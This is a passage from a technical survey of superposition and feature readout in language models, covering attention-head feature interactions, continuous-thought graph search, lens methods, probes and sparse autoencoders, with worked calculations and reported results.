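Language models seem to do this in at least one case. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, gave Llama 3.1-8B Instruct prompts about nine objects in nine boxes and asked which box held a given object. Some heads find the box partly by its place in the list (first, second and so on). Each box has only one place, so these features exclude each other. The part of the query and key that carries them usually has two or three dimensions. In a plane, at least two of nine directions must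 be within 40 degrees of each other, so their cosine is at least 0.77. A second part that identifies the object has nine or ten dimensions.

### Tests in trained networks

Adler trained small attention layers to recognise stored pairs. Each of m items had exactly one partner, and in the main experiments the layers saw 16 items at a time, one per position. He then looked for the smallest total key dimension at which a layer made almost no errors. Over 64 to 512 items and embeddings with 16 to 64 dimensions, it was close to

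1.19 × m log m/d

This formula accounts for 94% of the variation, so the total key dimension required grows with the number of pairs and shrinks with d, as the theory predicts. Each layer took the highest score from any of its heads, without a softmax. Adding a softmax raised the required key dimension.

Several small heads did better than one large head with the same total key dimension, even though each item had only one partner to find. Adler attributes this to reduced interference, since each small head handles only part of the list. In his construction, a single head needs a dimension of order (m/d)² log m, while several heads together need only (m/d) log m. But he doesn't claim that every single-head design is this inefficient, and the random projection described above needs only order (m/d) log m with one head, as long as that is below d. A single head also cannot benefit from more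 than d dimensions, because W has only d rows and columns. For 256 items in 32 dimensions, Adler's fitted formula gives a key dimension of more than 50, which exceeds this limit.

His most realistic test used GPT-2's token embeddings, frozen during training, in a complete transformer layer. Each of 16 positions held the sum of two token embeddings. The network had to find the position that contained the current token's partner, from a stored list of 6,144 pairs, and name the other token there. Networks with several heads improved steadily and came close to perfect accuracy at a total key dimension of 512. With a single head and a key dimension of 256 or more, many training runs collapsed to zero accuracy and the rest stayed near 81%. The collapses suggest that training difficulties, as well as interference, limit single heads.

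Lee and colleagues studied superposition inside a single trained head more directly. In their toy task, each of 16 positions has two hidden lists of numbers, and the head has to find the position whose lists match the query's. When the total number of entries in the two lists was no greater than the number of dimensions in the head, training gave each entry a separate dimension. When there were more entries than dimensions, the entries overlapped, and an entry in the query also interacted with different entries in the key. Accuracy was still 99% in most settings, but it fell to about 85% when the entries varied continuously and the head had only eight dimensions. Lee and colleagues suggest that the softmax makes this compression possible because the correct position only needs to score higher than the others.

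They also looked for separate features in the queries and keys of language models. Their method averages the outer product of query and key over cases where a chosen feature matches, then subtracts the average over cases where it doesn't. The rank of the difference shows how many dimensions the feature uses. In Llama, categories such as fruits and animals used one dimension each. Swapping the five-dimensional part that represents five categories between two tokens moved much, but not all, of the attention from one token to the other, so the score must also depend on features the method didn't capture.

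Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, wrote the attention score of a trained model with 67 million parameters in almost the same form as the theoretical construction. They split its query and key matrices into rank-one parts, each of which reads one direction of the residual stream. The score is then a sum over pairs of parts, and each term multiplies a query part's readout at the current position by a key part's readout at the earlier one. One query part responds to forms of *to be* and similar verbs, and one key part responds to *it*. Together they detect phrases such as "it is". Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, also explain attention patterns by interactions between features.

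The trained model differs from the construction in two ways. Most parts have weights in several heads, so one pair can affect the scores in all of those heads. A pair's interaction also depends on the distance between tokens, because the model rotates queries and keys according to their positions. The strongest pair in one layer favors recent tokens almost regardless of their content. Removing its query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly.

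That layer has 15 active query parts and 48 active key parts, which form at most 720 pairs. A head with 64 dimensions could hold this many parts without overlap. But the method favors explanations with few active parts, so the small number doesn't establish how many pairs the layer could test. Lee and colleagues also don't settle how often heads in language models use superposition.

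## Continuous thoughts that hold several graph nodes at once

A single inner product can compare everything in one vector with an earlier position. A transformer can use this to search a graph if one vector holds all the nodes the search has reached so far.

Language models often solve a problem in steps by writing intermediate text, called a chain of thought. At each step the model chooses one token and reads that token's embedding as its next input. In a continuous chain of thought, the model skips the choice and feeds its last hidden vector back as the next input. Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as Coconut. The vector can be a weighted sum of several embeddings, so the model doesn't have to commit to one token. Researchers call such a sum a superposition even if the embeddings are orthogonal, so here the word doesn't imply more features than dimensions.

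### Searching a graph with a sum of nodes

In the graph-reachability task, the model receives a list of one-way edges, a root node and two candidate nodes. Exactly one candidate can be reached from the root, and the model has to name it. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, prove that a two-layer transformer can solve this task with continuous thoughts. If V_c is the set of nodes reachable within c steps, the c-th thought is

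t_c = (1/√|V_c|) Σ u_v

where the sum runs over all nodes v in V_c and u_v is the embedding of v. Each thought extends the search by one step in every direction at once, which is a breadth-first search. The number of thoughts therefore only has to match the longest of the shortest paths in the graph. For transformers with a fixed number of layers that write their steps as text, the best known result takes on the order of n² steps for n nodes. Zhu and colleagues leave open whether text really needs more steps than continuous thoughts.

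The network computes the next thought as follows:

1. In the prompt, a marker token follows each edge. The first layer copies the edge's source node and target node to this marker and keeps them in separate subspaces.
2. In the second layer, the query is the current thought and the key at each marker is the edge's source. Their inner product is positive if the source is in the sum and zero otherwise, so the head spreads its attention evenly over the edges that leave reached nodes.
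3. The head returns the average of these edges' targets and adds it to the current thought.
4. The feed-forward layer reads the coefficient of every token, sets it to 1 if it exceeds a threshold and to 0 if it doesn't, and adds up the embeddings again. A normalisation then scales the result to length one.

In a graph with six nodes and the edges A→B, A→C, B→D, C→D, C→E and F→E, the root is A and the candidates are E and F. After one step the thought contains A, B and C, each with coefficient 1/√3. Five edges start at these nodes. If the key matrix multiplies the sources by 30, each of the five gets e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the weight of any other position, so each has almost exactly one fifth of the attention. Since the marker's vector also has length one and holds three items, each edge adds its target with a coefficient of 1/(5√3), or about 0.115.

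| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current thought | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0.577 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added by attention | 0 | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.577 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0 |
| After the threshold | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Next thought | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0 |

D gets twice as much as E because two edges lead to it. The threshold is 1/(4n), or 0.042 for six nodes. The construction keeps the traces left by positions that got slight unintended attention below 0.010, so the threshold removes them. It also makes all the coefficients equal, so differences between nodes don't build up from step to step.

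The threshold of 1/(4n) is too high for dense graphs. The proof bounds the weakest new node's weight from below by counting the targets, but the attention divides by the number of selected edges. When more than about 2.3n edges leave the reached nodes, the weight of a node with only one incoming edge falls below the threshold. A threshold of 1/(4n²) avoids the problem, because the construction can make the accidental traces as small as necessary.

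After the last thought, the model receives a special answer token. The first layer copies the thought to this token, and the second layer adds the two candidates. After the threshold, each reached node has a value of 1, and being a candidate adds 1. E is both reached and a candidate, so it has 2. A, B, C and D were only reached and F is only a candidate, so each has 1. Normalisation turns these values into readouts of 0.63 for E and 0.32 for the others, so E, the right answer, has the highest readout.

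### What a trained network's thoughts contain

Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 768 dimensions and eight heads from scratch on artificial reasoning problems from the ProsQA dataset that take three or four steps to solve. The training set has 14,785 problems and the test set has 419. The graphs average about 23 nodes and 36 edges. In stage i of training, the network produces i continuous thoughts and then has to predict the i-th node on a given solution path.

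The network answered nearly all test questions correctly. The same network with an ordinary chain of thought reached about 75%, no better than without one, and a 12-layer network with a chain of thought reached 83%. Guessing gives 50%. These text chains contain only one path, so the network has to choose the right branch at the start. The experiment has no baseline that writes out the whole search, which would be a fairer comparison with a vector that holds many branches.

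To see what the thoughts contain, the researchers took their inner products with all node embeddings. They sorted the nodes into groups that partly contain one another. Reachable nodes are within i steps of the root at thought i, frontier nodes are exactly i steps away, and the optimal node is the frontier node on the solution path. These are the means, averaged here over three training runs that gave similar results:

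| Nodes | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet reachable | −0.32 | −0.15 | −0.03 | −0.25 |
| Reachable | 3.64 | 1.45 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Frontier | 5.20 | 2.59 | 2.02 | 2.23 |
| Optimal | 6.59 | 4.85 | 5.96 | 9.35 |

The group means fall in the expected order, but a readout's reliability depends on how much the groups overlap. Zhu and colleagues plot the distributions as histograms and give only the means as numbers, so we can't calculate an error rate from the table. The means do show that the readouts of reachable nodes become very unequal. If 15 nodes are reachable by the fourth thought and one of them is optimal, the 15 readouts add up to 9.0, and the optimal node alone contributes 9.35. The other 14 must average about zero, close to the mean of −0.25 for nodes that the search hasn't reached. Even if all 23 nodes were reachable, the others would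 average only 0.2.

In the first thought, by contrast, if there are two frontier nodes, the one off the solution path averages 3.8, far above the unreached nodes. The early thoughts therefore seem to hold several nodes, while the fourth holds mostly one. That is enough for the task, which only requires distinguishing the right candidate from the wrong one, so high accuracy doesn't show that a threshold could recover the whole set of reachable nodes.

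The attention scores show a similar change. At the first step, the scores summed over the heads were 2.12 ± 1.07 (standard deviation) for edges that leave reachable nodes and 0.04 ± 0.07 for other edges. By the fourth step, they were 0.29 ± 0.66 and 0.12 ± 0.20, so the two groups overlapped heavily. Edges on the solution path still scored much higher, at 2.23 ± 1.35.

The network still favored the optimal node and solved nearly every problem when the researchers trained it to predict a random frontier node at each stage instead of a node on the solution path. Training on the solution path therefore doesn't seem to explain the preference. The researchers don't explain this result, but the prompt names the candidates before the thoughts begin, so the network could be using them to guide its search.

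### Why training keeps several branches

Training on one path per graph could easily teach a network to follow a single branch. Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Superposition*, analyse why it doesn't. They assume that the first layer already copies the edges, and study a second layer with orthogonal embeddings and attention without a softmax. One number, μ, describes how strongly an edge adds its target when its source is in the thought. If λ_v is the current coefficient of node v, its next coefficient is

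λ_v + μ Σ λ_u

where the sum runs over all reached nodes u with an edge to v. In the six-node graph, the next coefficients are 0.58 for A, 0.58(1 + μ) for B and C, 1.15μ for D, 0.58μ for E and 0 for F.

During training, a softmax turns these coefficients into a prediction of the next node. Training changes μ in proportion to the number of edges from reached nodes into the correct next node, minus the average of this number over all nodes, weighted by the probabilities the network currently gives them. If the path is A→C→E, one edge from a reached node leads to E. The weighted average is 0.79 at μ = 0, so training raises μ until the average reaches 1, at μ = 0.89. D then has a probability of 21% and E has 13%.

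A much larger μ would favor D, which has two incoming edges. At μ = 10, D would have 99% of the probability and E, the right answer, only 0.3%. Since the number of incoming edges doesn't indicate which node leads to the goal, training on E stops μ from rising that far.

μ would grow forever instead of reaching a limit if the path ended at D, the node with the most incoming edges. It would also grow forever if training rewarded the network for the total probability of all reachable nodes, because a larger μ always moves probability away from unreachable ones.

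Zhu and colleagues tested the prediction in a two-layer network that reached 96.2% accuracy. As a stand-in for μ, they measured how much higher frontier edges score than other edges. At the first thought, this difference rose for about 125 epochs (passes through the training data) and then levelled off near 60. When the loss rewarded all reachable nodes instead, the difference kept rising. The network learned the second thought much faster, and the same pattern appeared in the third and fourth thoughts before the network had trained on them.

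The plateau is consistent with the theory, but it doesn't fully explain why several branches survive. Transformers usually divide scores by √d_head before the softmax, which is 9.8 for this network. Even then, a score difference of 60 gives a frontier edge about 450 times the weight of a non-frontier edge, so the non-frontier edges get almost no weight. Several branches survive because the frontier edges have similar scores, but the experiment doesn't measure the differences among them.

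The same paper analyses how the network learns to give the answer. A node's final score is μ_A times its coefficient in the last thought, plus μ_R if it is a candidate. μ_R must be large enough for the correct candidate to outscore any reached non-candidate with a larger coefficient. It raises both candidates' scores equally, so the choice between them depends only on their coefficients in the thought. In theory, μ_A and μ_R grow without limit at a fixed ratio, but in the experiment they rose together and levelled off after about five epochs.

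### Pretrained models tend to keep one candidate

In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) repeated the search task with networks trained from scratch and with pretrained language models fine-tuned to use continuous thoughts. They then removed the thoughts and measured accuracy again.

| Network | Training | Accuracy with thoughts | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|
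| 2 layers | from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| 12 layers | from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | fine-tuned | 100% | 100% |

The fine-tuned models don't need their continuous thoughts to reach the answer. In GPT-2, the final answer dominates from the first thought on, so the model seems to find it while reading the question and then carry it along. In the small networks trained from scratch, the thoughts mostly contain the correct next node but also give substantial probability to its neighbors.

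The drop in the first two rows probably overstates how much the search matters. Guessing between the two candidates would give 50% accuracy, so a network with 13.8% must often name something other than a candidate, perhaps because it never had to answer without thoughts during training. For the fine-tuned models, the researchers compared only the probabilities of the two candidates. The two groups also learned from different versions of the task, so pretraining isn't the only difference between them. Training from scratch doesn't guarantee a search either. In networks with 8 or 12 layers, the answer appeared early in the thoughts, but the intermediate nodes didn't.

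Other work from 2026 also questions the evidence for a search in fine-tuned models. Hao and colleagues had interpreted the probabilities in Coconut's first thought as several branches under consideration. According to *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026), the most probable node there is already the model's final answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) compares Coconut with control models that lack its feedback loop or its training schedule. Some controls show the same patterns, so the patterns alone can't prove that the loop performs a search. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that Coconut relies on shortcuts on ProsQA, while a GPT-2 version for school mathematics problems showed the weakest shortcut behavior. It also finds that Coconut's reasoning breaks down when the model gets fewer thoughts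 than usual.

For larger models, researchers have mostly tested a simpler method called Soft Thinking, which needs no training. It feeds back an average of token embeddings, weighted by the model's next-token probabilities. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, Rizvi-Martel and colleagues replaced individual averages with the embedding of the most probable token. The model's internal vectors hardly changed, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.996. Most of the averages were already close to a single token, but equal-weight averages of 3, 10 or 15 tokens also collapsed towards one token in the middle layers.

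*The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (Backour, 2026) shows the collapse by asking a model to name the color of a mixed input. The input is a vector that combines three words, such as *blood*, *grass* and *sky*, with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%. A model that kept the mixture would give the three colors those same probabilities. The tested model gave the first word's color 99.5% on average.

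Backour also scored how well the final layer preserves mixtures of two words, where 1 is perfect and 0 means that only the word with the larger share remains. The score fell from 0.63 in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 0.13 in the 27-billion-parameter model. Untrained networks with the same architectures scored 0.82 and 0.61, so training causes much of the loss. In Gemma 4, the score fell from 0.48 in the smallest model tested to 0.16 in the largest.

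Turning the vector into probabilities at every step can destroy a mixture even in a model that preserves it perfectly. Let u be the difference between the weights of two options. If the two options have no common bias, Backour finds that the next difference is

tanh(Lu/2)

where L measures how differently the two options predict the next token. Suppose that the weights start at 55% and 45%. With L = 4 they reach 97% and 3% after five steps. With L = 1 they become almost equal, so the model forgets which option was ahead. The change happens at L = 2, and the values measured in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 were mostly higher. This calculation applies to Soft Thinking. Coconut feeds back the hidden vector without computing probabilities, and the two-layer construction avoids the problem by making all coefficients equal after each step.

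None of these tests covers a large language model trained with continuous thoughts from the beginning. In the tests on large models, researchers inserted mixtures into models trained on ordinary text, where every input is a single token.

### How many nodes fit in one thought

The proof assumes that all token embeddings are exactly orthogonal. A thought can then hold every node in the graph without interference, but the embeddings need one dimension per token in the vocabulary. The construction uses three subspaces of this size, one each for the thought, the sources of edges, and the targets of edges. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would therefore need at least 150,000 dimensions, about twelve times as many as GPT-3 has.

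The experiments stay far below this limit. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues report that the simplified version of the task has a vocabulary of 40 tokens. Three orthogonal copies take up 120 of the network's 768 dimensions.

With random embeddings, a thought holding k equally strong nodes would have noise of √(k/d) relative to one node's signal. For 20 nodes in 768 dimensions, a threshold halfway between the expected scores of present and absent nodes would give the wrong result in about 0.1% of tests, or about a 2% chance of any error among 23 nodes. But the attention heads compare the thought with the edges in only 96 dimensions, where about 14% of the edges from unreached nodes would get more than half the score of a match. The network would have to learn better directions than random ones, and 96 dimensions are enough to make 40 tokens orthogonal.

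New nodes are harder to detect than old ones. In the construction, a node reached by one of E selected edges enters with a coefficient of 1/(√3 E), and the rest of the thought adds noise of about 1/√d. With 36 edges and 4,096 dimensions, both are about 0.016, so the feed-forward layer couldn't distinguish a new node from an absent one. Larger weights in the head's output matrix can make the new nodes as strong as the old ones. The noise law for equally strong items then applies again, and under it a thought with 4,096 dimensions can hold 37 items from a dictionary of 100,000 and be read with almost no errors. Because E differs between graphs, fixed weights can only roughly equalize the strengths.

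Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that width matters more than depth in practice. They trained four networks with about 15 million parameters each:

| Layers | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 768 | 96.0% |
| 4 | 544 | 91.8% |
| 8 | 384 | 81.6% |
| 12 | 320 | 72.4% |

Networks with 64 dimensions or fewer never exceeded 68.3%, even with 12 layers. With eight heads, a 64-dimensional network has only eight dimensions per head, so 40 token directions have to overlap strongly. Interference could therefore explain why the narrowest networks failed. It is a less likely explanation for the 12-layer network in the table, whose heads have 40 dimensions, just enough for 40 orthogonal tokens. None of these experiments measures capacity directly, which would mean keeping the width fixed and increasing the number of nodes.

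## Reading the residual streams of trained language models

A researcher studying a graph-search network has a list of every node that a thought could contain. Nobody has a comparable list of features for the middle layers of a language model, so researchers first have to find vectors to test for. These vectors usually come from the model's output vocabulary, labelled examples, or a dictionary that a second network learns from the model's activations (the residual-stream vectors it computes while processing text).

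### Vectors from the output vocabulary

A language model scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the final residual stream with that token's row in a matrix called the unembedding. In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist applied the same matrix to earlier layers. This "logit lens" gives a ranked list of tokens at every layer and needs no training, but it assumes that all layers use the same directions for the same tokens. The assumption holds fairly well in late layers and poorly in early ones.

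The later "tuned lens" trains a linear map for each layer to predict the model's final output. According to Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), it tends to skip ahead to the answer while the model is still working on an intermediate step. The paper introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures the map instead of training it:

1. For one position in one layer, calculate how a tiny change to the residual stream would change the final layer's residual stream, at that position and all later ones. These derivatives form a d × d matrix, the Jacobian.
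2. Average the matrix over positions and over 1,000 prompts.
3. Multiply the unembedding by the average. Each row of the result is a probe vector for one token in that layer.

Apart from normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its probe vector with the residual stream. A high score means that, averaged over many contexts, the residual stream's content would make the model more likely to output the token now or later. The logit lens is the special case in which the averaged matrix is the identity.

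The lens can show steps that never appear in the text. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", *spider* appears in the middle layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculates (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21, 42 and 49 reach the top of the list in successively later layers. In roughly the first third of the layers, the readouts are mostly noise.

The vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so the probe vectors overlap and near-synonyms often get the highest scores. To get a less redundant list, the researchers search for a small set of these vectors whose weighted sum approximates the residual stream. In the middle layers, typically about 25 vectors improve the approximation more than random vectors would. Together they explain at most 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors do. Most of the residual stream therefore remains unread,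 and a concept without a one-token name may not show up clearly.

A high score also doesn't mean that the word occurred in the text. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and counted a word as present if it ranked among the top 25 in any middle layer. After the single word *shark*, the readout included *whale*, *ocean* and *submarine*. When all the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 counted as present after the model had read only the first few. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read counted as present, however long the list became. The researchers conclude that the model represents the shared category through its members. Anyone using the lens to find which animals a text has mentioned would get dozens of false positives.

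### Directions learned from labelled examples

A linear probe is a vector fitted to labelled activations. The simplest probe is the average activation on texts with a property minus the average on texts without it. Logistic regression instead adjusts the vector until its inner product with the activations separates the two groups as well as possible, so it can turn the probe away from interfering directions. Both kinds of probe test only for properties that someone has labelled.

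In *Bag of Dims*, Nalagatla (2026) tested an even simpler detector. He ran every vocabulary token through a model on its own and recorded only the sign of each coordinate in the residual stream. For each of 175 categories, such as animals or emotions, he chose 50 example tokens and kept the coordinates whose signs best separated them from the rest of the vocabulary. A token's score is the share of these coordinates that have the expected sign. This is an inner product of two lists of signs, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

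He reports the results as AUC, the probability that a random member of the category scores higher than a random token outside it. The average AUC across categories was 0.975 for Gemma 3-4B, 0.978 for Qwen3-32B, 0.980 for Qwen 3.5-4B and 0.993 for Mistral 7B.

Even with an AUC of 0.98, about 2% of the tokens outside a category outrank a random member on average. In Qwen 3.5-4B, which has a vocabulary of 248,000 tokens, that is about 5,000 tokens, far more than the 50 in the category. The last two columns below are estimates that assume normally distributed scores with the same spread for members and other tokens.

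| Model | AUC | Other tokens above a random member | False positives when the threshold finds 25 of 50 members | False positives when it finds 45 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5-4B | 0.980 | 5,000 | 460 | 13,000 |
| Mistral 7B (32,000 tokens) | 0.993 | 220 | 8 | 450 |

Some of these false positives would be animal words that count as non-members only because they aren't among the 50 examples. For a category with few members beyond its examples, the detector can shorten a list of candidates but can't reliably identify a single token as a member.

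Nalagatla also trained logistic regression on the same categories. It reached an AUC of 0.9997, compared with 0.9814 for the signs, which means that the share of other tokens that outrank a random member fell from 1.86% to 0.03%, a factor of about 60. If the probe does equally well on tokens it wasn't trained on, training could help a great deal with rare categories, although Nalagatla concludes that it adds almost nothing.

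He interprets the results as evidence that individual coordinates carry the model's features. But sign agreement measures angles whether or not the original coordinates are special. After a random rotation of the space, two vectors at an angle of θ degrees still agree in sign in about a fraction 1 − θ/180 of the coordinates.

Tokens in running text are harder to read than isolated ones. For 77 cases in which a word has two meanings, Nalagatla compared the word's scores for a category in two contexts, one that fits the category and one that doesn't. In three of the four models, the word scored higher in the fitting context in 77% to 80% of cases, where guessing would give 50%.

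### Dictionaries learned without labels

A sparse autoencoder finds candidate features without labels. It learns a probe vector v_i, a bias b_i and a feature direction u_i for each of thousands of features, and it works in two steps:

f_i = ReLU(v_i · x + b_i)

x̂ = Σ f_i u_i

The encoder uses the same inner product, bias and threshold as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. Some versions replace the ReLU with a cutoff that leaves larger values unchanged, or keep only the k highest readouts. Training penalizes the difference between x and its reconstruction x̂, as well as having many active features.

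Because nobody knows a language model's true features, it is hard to tell whether an autoencoder has found them. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A good score on those evaluations is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the true features.

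Even with the right dictionary, a one-step encoder, which takes a single inner product per feature, cannot always calculate the exact probability that a feature is present. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* for features that are independently present or absent, with Gaussian noise added to their sum. If a feature's direction overlaps with another one without being parallel to it, no choice of bias or activation function makes the encoder's calculation exact.

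They illustrate the reason with a lawn that could be wet from rain or from a sprinkler. A wet roof makes rain more likely and therefore the sprinkler less likely, even though the sprinkler's water doesn't reach the roof. Statisticians call this effect "explaining away". How much the roof matters depends on how wet the lawn is, so no fixed weighted sum of the two measurements gives the right probability in every case. The theorem doesn't cover encoders that keep the k highest readouts, because in those encoders whether one feature is active depends on all the others.

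### Reading, subtracting and reading again

An iterative decoder can use what it has already found to correct the next readout. Take three features, *Spanish*, *Portuguese* and *recipe*. The two languages have a cosine of 0.6, *Spanish* and *recipe* have 0.1, and *Portuguese* and *recipe* have 0.06. The residual stream contains *Spanish* with strength 2 and *recipe* with strength 1. Matching pursuit picks the highest readout, subtracts that feature and repeats:

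| Round | *Spanish* | *Portuguese* (absent) | *recipe* | Feature to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.10 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 2.10 × *Spanish* |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 × *recipe* |
| 3 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0 | none |

In the first round, any threshold low enough to detect *recipe* also produces a false positive for *Portuguese*. The subtraction removes the false positive. The estimated strengths of 2.10 and 0.99 are slightly off, but fitting both features to the original vector together gives exactly 2 and 1. Orthogonal matching pursuit does this refitting after every round.

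The method can also fail in its first round. When two features at right angles are present and an absent one lies halfway between them, the absent feature has the highest readout, as in the earlier example with features on a circle. Subtracting it leaves nothing, so the decoder stops with one wrong feature and a perfect reconstruction. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't prove that the decoder found the right features.

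In *From Flat to Hierarchical*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) build matching pursuit into a sparse autoencoder. Each round leaves a remainder at right angles to the direction just chosen, so the reconstruction error can only fall. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), this encoder can also run for more rounds than it did in training, whereas autoencoders trained to keep exactly k features often get worse when allowed to use many more.

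*The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the loss from using a one-step encoder instead of the best sparse solution the "amortization gap". This gap can be small. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared a trained encoder with a version of orthogonal matching pursuit that chose all its features at once, for an autoencoder with a specially structured dictionary. The two agreed on about 82% of the features they chose. Refitting the strengths improved the relative error by only 0.024 and made decoding 2.6 times slower. With an ordinary dictionary, where matching pursuit had to choose features one after another, it was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

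*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested FISTA, an iterative decoder that adjusts all the feature strengths together in small steps, on synthetic data with known features. With the true dictionary and enough dimensions, FISTA recovered the features almost perfectly, while sparse autoencoders scored between 0.2 and 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Most of that gap remained when FISTA replaced an autoencoder's encoder but used its learned dictionary, because subtracting other features helps little when their learned directions are wrong.

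Vafaii and colleagues therefore changed both parts. Their method, BeFOND, repeatedly updates its estimates so that overlapping features suppress one another, and its learning rule compensates for the slow learning of rare features. They tested it on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of 524,288 features. The first score below is the average accuracy on 113 classification tasks for classifiers limited to one feature. The second, RAVEL, averages how often an intervention changes the intended attribute and how well it leaves other attributes unchanged.

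| Method | Steps per input | One-feature accuracy | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 10 | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Another iterative method (mean-field) | 20 | 0.751 | 0.685 |
| One-step encoder, Matryoshka BatchTopK | 1 | 0.774 | – |
| One-step encoder, BatchTopK | 1 | – | 0.748 |
| Gemma Scope, a published set of autoencoders | 1 | 0.774 | 0.756 |

BeFOND did best, but the other iterative method did worse than the one-step encoders, so iteration alone doesn't explain the gain. The synthetic tests isolate the cause better. When Vafaii and colleagues removed the interactions between overlapping features, BeFOND recovered fewer true directions, and the drop was larger when the features overlapped more. They describe earlier results with iterative decoding on language models as mixed.

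### A shared component and related words

The noise formula √(k/d) assumes unrelated directions, and token embeddings deviate from this in two ways. First, many of them share a large component. In the models where Guha found widely spread cosines, the mean cosine is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Guha's tolerance, the mean plus two standard deviations, exceeds 0.2 in these models and approaches 1 in Gemma 7B, an extreme outlier. The tolerance is below 0.1 in the other group.

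Subtracting an average removes most of this offset, as it does in the smallest GPT-2. For example, when Nalagatla searched for categories without using labels, he measured each coordinate's sign relative to its average over the vocabulary. Otherwise, a few coordinates whose sign is nearly always the same would have dominated the comparison.

Subtracting an average doesn't separate related words. Guha found that the distribution of cosines extends further on the positive side, where pairs such as *cat* and *cats* lie. Some tokens are the nearest neighbor of ten or more others. False positives are therefore more likely to be plausible words than random ones, and so are harder to spot.

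Guha also tested the well-known word arithmetic of taking the embedding of *king*, subtracting *man* and adding *woman*. After he excluded tokens containing *king*, *woman* or *women*, both *queen* and *girl* were among the 40 tokens closest to the result, but *queen* wasn't the closest. He assumes that features in the residual stream have a similar geometry to embeddings, but treats this as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

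### Features that need more than one dimension

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that no single direction can represent. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. They grouped sparse autoencoder directions by cosine similarity and examined what each group represents. They found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the days of the week and months of the year form circles in calendar order.

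A single inner product is a poor test for a point on such a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, neighboring days are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.62, so a probe for Monday with a threshold of 1/2 also gives a positive result for Sunday and Tuesday. A threshold of 0.8 excludes them at full strength but misses a Monday of strength 0.7. Two inner products, one for each axis of the plane, determine the angle, which identifies the day at any strength.

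An autoencoder tends to cover the circle with many overlapping directions, because one direction per input gives a sparser description than two axes. One two-dimensional feature can then look like several separate ones in a list of the autoencoder's active features. Engels and colleagues also intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and found that the models use them to calculate with days and months.

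### The same network in other coordinates

The cosine between two feature directions can change while the network's outputs stay the same. Cain (2026) shows this in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* by multiplying a layer's activations by an invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by its inverse.

In the example of Garg and colleagues, the *cat* and *happy* directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine is 0.6. If we use the readouts of their two separate probes as new coordinates, the directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine drops to 0, although the network has not changed.

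This affects some readouts more than others. A weight vector in the next layer changes along with the activations, so its inner product with them stays the same. The same is true of probe vectors that come from the unembedding or from derivatives. But a researcher who uses a feature direction as its own probe gets a result that depends on the coordinates.

Cain tested this in two small image classifiers, whose predictions didn't change. The cosines between activations shifted by 0.13 on average in one network and 0.05 in the other. About 16% of the ten nearest neighbors changed. Cain reports about 28%, but that figure comes from the Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of neighbors the two lists share by the number of distinct neighbors across both. An overlap of 0.72 means that about 8.4 of the ten neighbors stayed.

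Transformers have less of this freedom in the residual stream. Their normalisation depends on the vector's length, so stretching some directions more than others would generally change the output. A rotation, which leaves cosines unchanged, can usually be built into the weights. Researchers still have to choose how to scale the activations for their analysis. One option is whitening, which rescales them to vary equally in all directions. Vafaii and colleagues whitened Gemma's activations before training their dictionary, while Gemma Scope used its own preprocessing, so overlap is measured differently in the two dictionaries.

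### Signs of error correction

When a model computes with overlapping features over many layers, small errors could build up. Hänni and colleagues argued in 2024 that such a network must suppress interference while preserving the features. It should therefore react less to a small push along a mixture of directions than to an equal push along a real feature.

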